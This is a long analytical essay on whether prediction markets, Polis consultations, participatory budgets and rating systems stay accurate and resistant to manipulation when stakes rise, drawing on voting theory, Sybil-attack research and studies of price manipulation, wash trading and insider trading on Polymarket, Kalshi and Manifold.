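# Do preference-aggregation tools that work at low stakes still work at high stakes?

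## What these tools do, and why stakes might change how they perform

An aggregation tool is any procedure that turns many people's judgements or wishes into one result, such as a price, a score, a ranking or a list of agreed statements. An election is the most familiar example. Four newer families of tool earned their good reputation mostly where little depended on the result, in hobby forecasting, online discussion, small neighbourhood budgets and website star ratings. Governments and companies now use them where money, power or safety depends on the result, and AI developers have begun to use them to ask the public how AI models should behave. It is unclear how much of the tools' reputation should carry over to these uses.

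### The four families

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if a stated event happens. If a contract on rain this Friday trades at 70 cents, we can read the price as a 70% chance of rain. Someone who thinks the chance is higher can buy and expect a profit, and the purchase pushes the price up. The contracts pay out or expire worthless after the resolution, which is the official decision on whether the event happened.

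Polis is software for large online consultations. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The software sorts people who voted alike into opinion groups, then looks for statements with support in every group. Several other consensus tools work similarly.

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and choose which ones to fund from a public budget. City staff usually check each proposal's cost and feasibility before the vote.

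Rating systems collect scores or comparisons from people who have used something and combine them into an average or ranking that influences the next user's choice. The thing rated might be a hotel, driver, seller or chatbot.

### Beliefs, wishes and experiences

Prediction markets pool beliefs about facts, budget votes and Polis pool wishes and values, and ratings pool experiences. The economist Robin Hanson, a longtime advocate of prediction markets, made part of this distinction on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said democracy aggregates values and information at once, but handles information badly. His proposed remedy is to "vote on values, but bet on beliefs".

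The distinction matters because a belief meets an outside check. It rains on Friday or it doesn't, and the market can pay those who were right. A wish has no such check, and even with perfectly honest voters the result depends on the counting rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
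|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

A wins if the rule is to count first places, with eight. B wins if a first place earns three points, a second two and a third one, with 44 points to C's 38. C wins if the winner must beat every rival head to head, and it beats B by 11 votes to 10. The voters all ranked the candidates honestly, and no later event will show which of the three results was right.

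Ratings fall somewhere between. A hotel guest's score partly reports a fact, such as whether the room was clean, but it also reflects the guest's mood, manners and hopes. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, treats this as a general problem of inferring preferences from behaviour, since habit, fatigue and strategy all shape what people choose. The chapter applies the point to people who rate answers used to train AI models, who may rate strategically if they expect to benefit.

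### What makes the stakes high

Stakes are what someone could gain or lose from the tool's result, in money, power, safety or reputation. They can rise in three ways, and one can happen without the others.

The first is how much a participant can gain. A contractor who hopes to build the winning project stands to gain far more from a budget vote than a resident who wants a new bench.

Results can also be more or less binding, meaning that the authority must carry them out. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) set out a scale for this in *Democratic AI is Possible*. At level 0 an authority decides alone. At level 1 a public process informs the authority, which interprets the output as it likes. At level 2 the process produces a finished decision that takes effect unless the authority vetoes or amends it under rules fixed beforehand, and at level 3 the authority loses its veto. Level 4 adds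 triggers that start the process, so the authority no longer chooses whether to hold it. At level 5 the public also controls the rules of the process. One organisation can occupy several levels at once. For example, the paper places the rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at level 4 and its broader policy advice at level 1.

The last is how hard the result is to reverse. Demolishing a building is permanent, unlike a bad rating, which can recover within months. A binding result may still be easy to undo, because an authority can bind itself for only two years, and an advisory result may lead to something permanent.

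Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving a weak process more binding power, because that locks in a poor decision. A process is weak if its participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if it breaks down under pressure from adversaries. Three long-standing results from economics and computer science describe how a process can break down.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Strategic reporting means giving an untruthful answer to influence the result. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by doing this. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no voting system is strategyproof unless it is trivial or involves chance. Mark Satterthwaite published his own version of the proof in 1975.

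In the form that Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give it, the theorem covers any rule that picks a single winner from three or more options and lets voters rank them in any order. Every such rule has at least one of these defects:

- one fixed voter always gets their favourite, whatever the others want;
- some option can never win;
- in some situation, a voter does better by misreporting.

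Hardly anyone would accept either of the first two, so in practice the third is unavoidable. Conitzer and Walsh illustrate it with three voters and three options, a, b and c. The option with the most first-place votes wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. Voter 1 votes for a and voter 2 for b. Voter 3 likes c best, then b, then a. If voter 3 votes honestly for c, all three options tie and a wins. If voter 3 falsely votes for b, b wins, which voter 3 prefers to a.

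There are ways around the theorem, but each has a drawback. One is to restrict the question to options that lie along a line, such as sums of money, where each person has an ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it. Suppose three neighbours want to spend $10, $20 and $60 on a party. If they take the average, they spend $30, but the third neighbour can raise that to $60 by claiming to want $150. If they take the middle figure instead, they spend $20, and the third neighbour cannot change that by exaggerating. The middle-figure rule is strategyproof, but it requires opinions that lie along one line, and opinions about whether to build a library or a playground do not. Another way is to draw one ballot at random and follow it, which gives no one a reason to lie, but few cities would spend a budget that way.

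The theorem shows that opportunities for manipulation exist, but not how often they arise. Laiho (2026), in *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*, points out that a single voter has almost no chance of swinging the outcome in a large electorate, so the danger shifts from individuals to groups. But if too many or too few members of a group vote strategically, they can end up with an outcome they like less than the one honest voting would have produced. Strategic voting is also not always harmful. Laiho cites the philosopher Aki Lehtinen's argument that it lets people express how strongly they feel, which a plain ranking leaves out. Conitzer and Walsh note, however, that it favours well-informed voters and hides how popular the abandoned options were.

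The theorem applies equally to a vote on pizza toppings and a vote on a dam. Voter 3 can gain by lying in either, but may not bother to work out how when the vote is about pizza. Higher stakes give voters a stronger motive to work it out.

### Sybil attacks

Besides reporting strategically on one ballot, a person can cast many ballots under false identities, which is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the problem and showed how hard it is to prevent. Without a trusted central authority to vouch for identities, a computer network can tell two strangers apart only by setting each a task that one of them could not do for both. Because the task must be light enough for the weakest honest participant, an attacker with a hundred times that participant's resources can pass as a hundred people. The network must also run the checks simultaneously, or an attacker can reuse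 the same resources for one identity after another. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers makes matters worse, since once enough false identities are inside, they can admit any number of others.

Changing how votes are counted does little to stop people from voting under extra names. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) reviews the theory and uses an earlier theorem by Vincent Conitzer to show that if a rule involves no chance and treats all options alike, it cannot both remove the incentive to vote under extra names and ensure that nobody does worse by voting. Protection has to come from outside the rule, usually from limiting how many identities a person can get.

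Fake accounts are often cheap to verify. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) reports a year of open-market prices for verifying fake accounts by phone. The average verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%.

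The same data offer weak evidence that demand rises with the stakes. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They attributed the difference to the messaging apps showing users' phone numbers, which means an influence campaign has to buy local accounts. That is plausible, but they inferred the campaigns from the prices and did not observe them.

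### Goodhart's law

Even without false ballots or false identities, a score can go wrong because people change their behavior to raise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) attributes this wording to Keith Hoskin and its fame to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

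*Embedded Agency* takes from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant a list of four mechanisms behind the law, which a hotel ranking can illustrate:

- Regressional: score and quality match imperfectly, so the top hotel is partly just lucky.
- Extremal: the score separates good from bad among ordinary hotels, but a hotel that pushes it to the limit, by coaxing every guest at checkout, has left the range in which the score meant much.
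- Causal: good hotels attract many guest photographs, but paying guests for photographs does not make a hotel good.
- Adversarial: an owner who knows the formula writes the reviews.

The first is present at any stakes and doesn't require bad intent. Higher stakes most directly increase the last, which requires someone with a reason to cheat.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the gap between a measure and the true goal as someone pushes the measure ever higher. In the weak form of the law, further pushing does nothing for the goal, and in the strong form it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps are. If all the errors are modest, the highest scorers are still mostly good. If a few items can have enormous errors, those items fill the very top of the list. This is a problem for a ranking in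 which only first place is rewarded, because everyone looks at the top.

### When an attack pays

None of this tells us whether anyone will actually attack. A simple condition helps. Let G be what the attacker gains if the result goes their way, Δp the amount by which the attack raises the chance of that, C the cost of the attack, q the chance of getting caught and F the loss that follows. The attack pays when

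G × Δp > C + q × F

Suppose an attacker buys 200 fake votes at $2 each, spending $400. If the prize is $100, the attacker loses money even if the votes guarantee a win. If the prize is a $50,000 contract and the votes raise the chance of winning it by five percentage points, they are worth $2,500 on average, so buying them is profitable if the expected penalty is below $2,100. Without a penalty, the votes would need to add only 0.8 percentage points to break even.

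The other two lines of stakes affect G. If the vote is only advisory and the council follows such advice one time in five, the $2,500 falls to $500 and the attack barely covers its cost. If the vote is binding but the city can cancel the contract after paying out a tenth of it, the attacker can gain only $5,000, the votes are worth $250, and the attack loses money.

Models of real attacks break C down further. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) studies a public ranking of chatbots. It adds together a one-off cost for software that recognises the target chatbot, a cost per account and a cost per vote. Since an attacker can spread the one-off cost over any number of votes, the paper recommends defences that raise the other two. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), on crowdsourced fact-checking, uses a similar sum and assumes that cost grows in step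 with the number of votes, at least for attacks of 5 to 15 votes and a few dozen accounts. It leaves out loss of reputation because the attacker discards the accounts afterwards. For such attackers, q × F is close to zero, so only C deters them.

To stop the attack on the $50,000 contract by price alone, the organiser would have to raise the cost of a fake vote above $12.50. Phone verification would add far less, about $52 for 200 accounts at the American price and $986 at the Japanese one. The organiser could instead rely on F, for example through a one-in-ten chance of detection and a loss of more than $21,000, but this works only on someone with a reputation and assets to lose.

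The condition is crude because it assumes an attacker considers only money and the odds of success. Many people will accept a financial loss to hurt an opponent or advance a cause.

### Why higher stakes might help

So far only G has changed. In reality, higher stakes would probably change every term, several of them in the defenders' favour.

High stakes draw in more people. Two hundred fake votes can matter a lot against 1,000 honest ones, but against 100,000 they amount to 0.2%, so Δp is smaller. High stakes also draw in better-informed people. In a prediction market, anyone who knows that a manipulated price is wrong can profit by trading against it, and the larger the market, the more profitable it is to find out. Journalists, rivals and courts also pay more attention, which raises both q and F. And an operator with a valuable tool can afford to defend it. The operator of the chatbot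 ranking in the leaderboard study was already putting the recommended defences in place when the study appeared.

This argument is good, but it does not apply equally to all four families. A trader profits from correcting a false price, while a resident who votes honestly against a fraudulent campaign gains only a tiny share in a better result, so a budget vote depends much more on its organisers. Researchers also disagree about how far the cost of an identity can rise. The leaderboard study recommends authentication partly because it is nearly free for honest users, who already have a phone number or an email address. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that any cost most people can afford is a "modest 'cost of doing business'" for a rich attacker, while a higher one shuts out poor but genuine participants. Both can be right at different stakes. On a $5 million contract,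 with the same five points to gain, a fake vote would have to cost more than $1,250 to deter the attack, and no public vote could charge honest voters that much. Past some point, the defence has to rely on checking who people are and punishing those who cheat.

Theory therefore does not settle whether the gain grows faster than the defences. The answer depends on the tool, the operator and the attackers, and finding it requires looking at what has happened in practice.

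### Three tests of survival

A tool still works when stakes rise if its result still tracks what it should, it resists manipulation, and both the losers and the authorities accept the result. Legitimacy is this acceptance of a result as rightful, including by those who lose from it. Ovadya and colleagues include similar qualities among their criteria for giving a process more power: robustness to strategic behaviour, the authority's commitment to act on the outcome, and buy-in from the public and those with most at stake.

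What the first and third tests demand differs from one family to the next.

| Tool | What the result should track | Who has to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | How often events really happen: of those priced at 70%, about 70% should occur | Traders who lost money on the resolution, and anyone who acts on the price |
| Polis | Statements that the whole affected public would support, including people who never logged in | Opinion groups whose favourite statements failed, and the ministry or council that asked |
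| Participatory budget | What residents want the money to go to | Backers of the losing projects, and the officials who must pay for the winners |
| Rating system | The quality that the next user will find | Sellers, workers or companies with low scores, and the platform that relies on the scores |

A tool can pass one test and fail another. If guests give five stars out of politeness, ratings drift to the top of the scale and stop distinguishing good hotels from mediocre ones, even though nobody has cheated. A consultation can be accurate and free of manipulation and still be ignored because a minister dislikes the result. Ovadya and colleagues also count false accusations under robustness, since a process is fragile if a loser can discredit an honest result merely by claiming that someone rigged it. To withstand such claims, organisers have to let outsiders check the count, but publishing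 more about how the process works also gives attackers more information.

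## Prediction markets and attempts to move the price

Many economists expected prediction markets to resist manipulation because traders can profit from correcting a false price. Researchers have tested this in laboratories, at racetracks and on working exchanges, and recent elections have added evidence from markets with billions of dollars of trading.

### How a price forms

On 1 September 2026, Polymarket's *2026 Midterm Elections predictions & odds* showed a 53% chance that Democrats would take the US Senate and offered about $190 for a winning $100 bet. These figures are equivalent because each contract costs 53 cents and pays $1 if the Democrats win, so $100 buys about 189 contracts. A trader who puts the chance at 60% expects to gain 7 cents per contract by buying, while one who puts it at 45% expects to gain 8 cents by taking the other side for 47 cents.

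Polymarket and its larger rival Kalshi match traders through an order book, a list of the prices at which people are offering to buy and sell. If one person offers 53 cents for "yes" and another offers 47 cents for "no", the exchange holds the dollar and later gives it to whoever was right. A large buyer uses up the cheapest offers and then has to pay more, so a big order moves the price.

Some smaller platforms set prices with a formula instead. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes the one used by Manifold, a hobbyists' site. Software holds a stock of "yes" and "no" contracts, and the price of "yes" is the "no" stock divided by the total. Suppose it holds 1,000 of each, which makes the price 50%. A trader pays in 105.5 units of the site's currency, and the software adds 105.5 new contracts to each stock. It then gives the trader enough "yes" contracts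 to bring the product of the two stocks back to a million. The trader gets 201 contracts at an average of 0.525 units each, leaving stocks of about 904.5 "yes" and 1,105.5 "no" and a price of 55%. Anyone who still thinks the probability is 50% can buy "no" at 0.45 units and push the price back down.

Under either system, people who stake more money have more influence on the price. The price can also be slightly inaccurate without any manipulation, because small traders tend to overpay for long shots.

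### From a $500 limit to $123.6 billion a month

The Iowa Electronic Markets, which economists at the University of Iowa opened in 1988, let each participant invest no more than $500. Much of the early evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from these markets. Polymarket opened in 2020 and Kalshi in 2021, and both accept far larger bets. Rasooly and Rozzi put Polymarket's trading in 2024 at about $7 billion. In October 2026 alone, trading across all platforms reached $123.6 billion, according to the investment firm a16z crypto, cited in Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). Such totals usually count each contract at the dollar it might pay, even if the buyer paid five cents, so the money at risk is smaller.

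Little of this money goes into questions that matter to governments. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) reports that about 85% of Kalshi's recent volume was in sports contracts and "combos", which bundle several outcomes into one bet, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%. Elections draw more money. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that trading on Kalshi and Polymarket totaled $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections, including $8 billion on the presidency, and $2.7 billion for the 2026 midterms. Traders have already exchanged $3.1 billion of contracts on the 2028 elections.

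Institutions traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi in October 2026, by the company's own count, up from $0.6 billion in April. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Chernikova that some of these professionals make their money from small traders' mistakes. They might correct a manipulated price, but with so much of the volume in sports, they may not be watching a Senate race in a small state.

### Why a manipulator might improve the price

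Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and the campaign wants the market to show 65%. To hold the price there, the campaign has to buy from everyone willing to sell at 65 cents. Each contract is worth 50 cents on average, so the campaign can expect to lose 15 cents on each, or $150,000 on a million contracts. The sellers can expect to gain the same amount.

Hanson and Oprea (2009) built a theory on this transfer in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. In their model, other traders know that a manipulator may be present but not exactly what price the manipulator wants. They allow for the average push, so it has no effect. If campaigns typically add five points, traders read 65% as 60%. Only the unpredictable part of the push still affects the price, and it works like random trading. Informed traders profit from random trades, so more of them make it worthwhile to become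 informed. Many traders who would never pay $20,000 for a private poll to win $10,000 would pay it for a share of $150,000. The price can therefore be more accurate on average than it would be without the manipulator.

In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson concluded from this that rich manipulators with legislative agendas would be good for markets on climate change. On this view, high stakes help because they bring in more people willing to lose money.

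The argument depends on informed traders having enough money. To sell a million contracts at 65 cents, they must put up the other 35 cents on each, or $350,000. The exchange keeps that money until the market resolves, and they have a 50% chance of losing all of it. An expected profit of 43% is attractive to a fund that can spread its money over many such bets, but less so to an amateur who would be staking a year's salary on one election.

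Informed traders also need the confidence to bet against a manipulator. They can't tell whether someone buying at 65 cents is a campaign trying to raise the price or a trader who has seen a good private poll. If they suspect the buyer has seen such a poll, they will not sell, and may even buy.

### When the loss looks cheap

For a campaign that spends $50 million, $150,000 is 0.3% of the budget. It may be worth spending if a higher price encourages donors and volunteers or brings favourable coverage. Some candidates have tried to get the effect for free. Giberson's *More on Prediction Market Manipulation* describes James Miceli, a candidate for Congress in Massachusetts, whose website urged visitors to buy "shares" in him on a play-money market. Most suspected cases are harder to interpret. Giberson also quotes a columnist on Hillary Clinton's suspiciously high price in an early presidential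 market. Her own camp might have been buying, a rival might have wanted to make her look like a manipulator, or both explanations might be wrong.

News organisations now quote these prices much as they quote polls, and several have data partnerships with the platforms. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) estimated the cost of moving a price to influence news coverage. They matched 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 with news articles and found 44,976 cases where concentrated one-sided trading accompanied a price move of at least five points. In the following days, journalists cited that market's odds about a third more often than in its ordinary weeks.

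They then divided the typical amount of trading behind a five-point move by the share of such moves that the press cited within a week. In the most obscure fifth of markets, a move took about $5,200 of trading, but journalists cited only 0.55% of moves. In the most prominent fifth, a move took about $57,000 and journalists cited 6.9%. Both work out to somewhat less than $1 million of trading per cited move, so a manipulator has no obvious financial reason to prefer obscure markets to prominent ones, or the reverse. The figure varied much more by topic, from $293,000 in culture and $455,000 in politics to $5.6 million in sports.

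The figure is an average over ordinary trading, and nobody has tried to buy coverage at that price. Real news often moves a market and attracts journalists at the same time, so trades don't cause all of the citations, which makes the estimate too low. But a manipulator who buys $1 million of contracts can sell them later, which makes it too high. As Ibrahim and Zaki point out, campaigns, industry groups and governments routinely spend more on less credible forms of publicity.

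The timing of a correction also matters. If a newspaper reports a price during two days when it is wrong, the article will mislead readers even if traders later profit by correcting the price.

### Early tests, in which the effects mostly faded

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the idea in a laboratory in their 2006 paper, *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*. Students traded an asset worth 0, 40 or 100, and each received a clue that ruled out one wrong value. In some sessions, the experimenters also promised half the traders a bonus for a higher price. Those traders bid more, but the others adjusted the prices they were willing to trade at, and the final prices were no less accurate than in sessions without the bonus.

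*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, a follow-up by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, tested whether manipulators could fool people who only watch the price. Outsiders had to forecast an asset's value from market prices, and some traders stood to gain from the forecasts. Those traders tried to distort the price, but the forecasts got no worse.

The result reversed when the manipulators had more money and a single aim. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded traders who cared only about misleading observers could destroy the information in the price, and the observers' forecasts suffered. Different incentives are a more plausible explanation than different research teams, since Porter worked on all three experiments. Traders who want only to distort the price keep pushing it even when that becomes expensive,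 which is when traders who want a trading profit as well as a bonus hold back.

Early tests outside the laboratory supported Hanson. Colin Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on randomly chosen horses at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. The odds moved visibly, but the effect vanished within about 20 minutes, according to Rasooly and Rozzi's summary of the results. Distorted odds are relatively easy to correct at a racetrack, because regular bettors have seen many similar races and broadly agree on what the odds should be.

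Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed 15 bets to try to move prices in two related Iowa markets on the 2000 presidential election. Prices moved and soon returned close to their old level. They also collected attempts from the early 20th century, when politicians often bet on themselves to look like winners, and again found little lasting effect. The historical cases are weak evidence, since nobody knows what the price would have been without the attempt. Fifteen bets on one election are also too few to detect a small effect that lasts for weeks.

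### Random bets in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose 817 markets on Manifold, on subjects including the presidential election, the war in Ukraine and the Oscars. They randomly assigned the markets to three groups. In one group they bought "yes" until the price rose five points, in another they bought "no" until it fell five points, and they left the third alone. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups can be attributed to the bets.

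The bets opened a 10-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups. If traders had fully corrected the false prices, the gap would have closed.

| Time after the bet | Remaining gap, in points | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Traders reversed some of the effect, mostly in the first week, but more than half remained after two months. This contradicts the earlier consensus that manipulation affects prices only briefly.

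In their model, the price may not fully recover from a push for two reasons. First, traders dislike risk and have limited funds, so each one bets only enough to move the price part of the way back to the level they think is right. In a simulation with 11 traders of modest means, the price settled after recovering only about 40% of a five-point push. Second, traders learn from the price. Someone who sees 55% may conclude that others know something and raise their own estimate. In the extreme case where everyone adopts the market price as their own estimate, nothing pulls the price back.

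The model implies that busy markets should recover better, and they did. After a week, traders had undone 33% of the push in markets with an above-average number of participants and 17% in the rest. In markets with the most trading in the previous day, they had undone about half, compared with 19% elsewhere. Part of the effect therefore remained even in the busiest groups. Traders also undid more of the push where the forecasting site Metaculus had an independent estimate for the same question (47%, compared with 23% where it did not), though there were few such markets and the difference could be chance.

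It is unclear how far this result carries over to Kalshi or Polymarket, because Manifold ran on a play currency called Mana. Users could buy 100 Mana for $1 but could redeem it only as donations to charity. The researchers left out any market that would have cost more than 200 Mana to move, so no bet cost them more than $2. The average market had 27 traders. A user who noticed the false price could win about a dollar for charity and a slightly higher place on a leaderboard, a much weaker incentive than the profit Hanson and Oprea had in mind.

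Still, the users did care about money. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that Mana would soon be worth a tenth as much when donated to charity, the value of donations to the most popular fund rose more than 200-fold within a week. Manifold's prices were also generally well calibrated, meaning events priced at 40% happened about 40% of the time.

A second experiment tested whether real money made a difference. Manifold briefly offered markets in "Sweepcash", which users could exchange for dollars at nearly one for one. From December 2024 to February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi moved 110 of these markets by four points each, spending an average of $15.72 per market and never more than $175. Prices again recovered only in part, and a gap remained on each of the six days with full data. In markets with recent trading, users had undone 43% of the push, compared with 51% in similar Mana markets,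 so real money alone made no clear difference. But the sums were still tiny, and the experiment shows more about small, quiet markets than about a presidential race.

In theory, a manipulated price could recover faster or more slowly in a large market. More traders and more money should speed up the correction. But moving the price by five points costs much more in a large market, so reversing the move does too, and other traders are more likely to take a very expensive bet as a sign that the bettor knows something. Rasooly and Rozzi think a price change of a given size might last longer in a very valuable market. They also made only one bet per market, while a determined manipulator could bet every day.

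### Two large bets on presidential elections

Some of the 817 Manifold markets were about the 2024 presidential election, but the researchers' bets there cost $2 at most. On larger exchanges, two traders have bet millions of dollars on a presidential candidate.

In 2012, one customer of Intrade, an exchange based in Ireland, placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney in the final two weeks of the US presidential campaign. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi studied the exchange's records in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (2016) and found that this trader lost nearly $4 million. During those two weeks, Intrade's prices implied that Barack Obama's chances were several points lower than prices on Betfair, a larger British exchange, did. This suggests manipulation, and if so, it worked for a while. Traders could have profited by betting on Obama on Intrade and against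 him on Betfair, but Betfair did not admit Americans and moving money between the two exchanges was slow. Rothschild and Sethi could not prove a motive. The trader may have expected Romney to win, or may have been insuring other investments against an Obama win.

In October 2024, accounts on Polymarket bet about $30 million on Donald Trump, and the market's price for a Trump win rose to around 60% while most polling forecasts were close to even. Many commentators suspected a campaign to make Trump look more likely to win. The accounts belonged to a French trader who called himself Théo. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had no political aim and thought the polls underestimated Trump. He also said he had paid for his own polls, which asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. Polymarket said it had found no manipulation. Trump won, and the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis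 later estimated the trader's profit at about $85 million.

Before election day, outsiders had little basis for telling these traders apart, since both bet enormous sums on one side and held the price above other estimates. Someone who bet confidently against the first would have earned a share of $4 million, but the same bet against the second would have lost heavily. Traders who remember Théo will be more hesitant to bet against the next huge one-sided position, which makes the price a little easier to manipulate. His win also doesn't show that 60% was the right price, since an event with a 50% chance happens half the time.

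### Wash trading

Traders can also inflate a market's volume through wash trading, which means trading with themselves, usually through several accounts. This costs little where an exchange charges no fees and lets anyone open an anonymous account, as Polymarket's international exchange did in 2024. People often do it to earn a reward. Many users expected Polymarket to issue its own digital currency and distribute it according to how much each account had traded.

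In October 2024, *Fortune* reported an estimate by the risk firm Chaos Labs that about a third of the volume on Polymarket's presidential market was wash trading. Sethi and three colleagues at Columbia University studied the whole exchange in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2025). They searched the public record for groups of accounts that opened positions and soon closed them, trading mostly with one another. They classified about a quarter of all volume over three years as probable wash trading, and nearly 60% in one week of December 2024. Because the method infers intent from trading patterns, the total may include some honest automated trading.

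Wash trading need not make a forecast less accurate, because selling to oneself at 53 cents leaves the price at 53 cents, but it misleads people about how much to trust the forecast. Journalists and researchers take high volume as a sign that a price is hard to move, and Manifold's busier markets did recover faster. However, fake trades don't add traders who would correct an error. The $8.5 billion of election trading in 2024 includes Polymarket's volume, so it probably overstates the amount of genuine trading.

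### Accuracy when billions are at stake

Prediction markets in the 2024 presidential campaign give little support to the claim that larger bets make prices more accurate. In *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election* (2025), Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang compared more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the campaign. On PredictIt, where no one could put more than $850 into a contract, 93% of markets predicted the right outcome, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, by far the largest exchange. This doesn't prove that larger bets make prices less accurate, because the exchanges offered different questions and Polymarket's may have been harder.

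The November 2026 midterms were a new test. Two days before the vote, Kalshi gave the Democrats a 69% chance of winning the Senate and a 92% chance of winning the House, and Polymarket was within three points on both (Croucher, 2026, *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory*). The Democrats won both. The most prominent miss was the South Carolina Senate race, where both exchanges gave the Republican, Darline Graham, a 70% chance on the afternoon of the election, and she lost to Annie Andrews (Reuters, 2026, *Democrat Andrews' South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds*).

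One such miss means little, because candidates priced at 70% should lose three times in ten. A high score across all races can also mean little. In the Reuters article *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98% accurate. But most seats in Congress are safe, so anyone who backed the obvious favourite everywhere would also have scored well.

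Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* comparison of prediction markets with other forecasts of the same races. For most of the campaign, the markets did no better than statistical forecasts built on polls and other indicators. They did better only near election day, when the polls and forecasts had become stale.

Morris (2026), who runs FiftyPlusOne and so has an interest in the result, reports the comparison in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*. The newspaper used Brier scores, which square the gap between the stated probability and what happened. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses, and lower is better. FiftyPlusOne's model beat both exchanges over the whole campaign but lost to them on individual races in the final days. Every day since 1 August, the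 model had given the Democrats better odds of controlling the Senate than either exchange had.

Williams (2026), writing for Fox, which has a data partnership with Kalshi, was more favorable to the markets. *Prediction markets vs. polls* found that they largely beat late polls at picking the winners of several key races. The two findings are compatible because a market can combine a poll's snapshot of voters with older polls, past results and last-minute news, much as a statistical forecast does. Several political scientists told Croucher that the markets largely reflect the polls.

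If so, the markets do well when the polls do, and both can fail together. The races in a midterm also tend to swing in the same direction, so hundreds of correct calls in one Democratic wave amount to far fewer independent tests. The markets did less well elsewhere in 2026. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* on surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin.

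These comparisons don't separate honest error from manipulation, and they don't cover traders with inside knowledge, tampering with the event itself or disputed resolutions. They do show that a market price adds most to other forecasts in the last few days before an election. By then campaigns and donors have already spent most of their money. Anyone who wanted to influence them with a false price would have acted weeks earlier, when the markets had no advantage over a good statistical model.

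## Prediction markets and traders who know or control the outcome

Someone who pushes a price away from the truth usually loses money, because the contract pays out on what happened. But the payout is no threat to a trader who already knows what will happen, can change the event, or can influence the people who decide the resolution.

When little money is at stake, few people bother to exploit inside information or influence the outcome. With a $500 limit, the Iowa markets would hardly tempt a soldier to risk prison, and Manifold's play money gives people little reason to threaten a journalist. Polymarket and Kalshi offer far larger prizes, and since 2025 they have had to deal with all of these problems.

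### Who pays for an insider's profit

Insider trading here means betting on confidential information that the trader has a duty not to use. Suppose a military raid has a 10% chance of happening, and ordinary people buy 100 contracts on a hunch, each paying $1 if it happens. With only these buyers, sellers break even at 10 cents a contract. But an officer who knows whether the raid is on buys another 100 contracts if it is and none if it isn't, and the sellers can't tell the officer's orders from anyone else's. Nine times in ten they sell 100 contracts and owe nothing, and one time in ten they sell 200 and owe $200. On average, they sell 110 contracts and owe $20, so they have to charge about 18 cents a contract to break even. Ordinary buyers then lose an average of about 8 cents per contract to the officer.

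If the ordinary buyers notice and leave, the officer is the only buyer left, and nobody will sell to him or her for less than a dollar. Trading stops, so there is no forecast. Jindra and Golemac (2026), in *Should Prediction Markets Allow Trading On Nonpublic Info?*, take this argument from the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. It is the reverse of Hanson's argument that a manipulator's losses attract informed traders, because honest researchers also need other traders to lose money to them, and an insider takes that money first.

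### Bets on a secret raid

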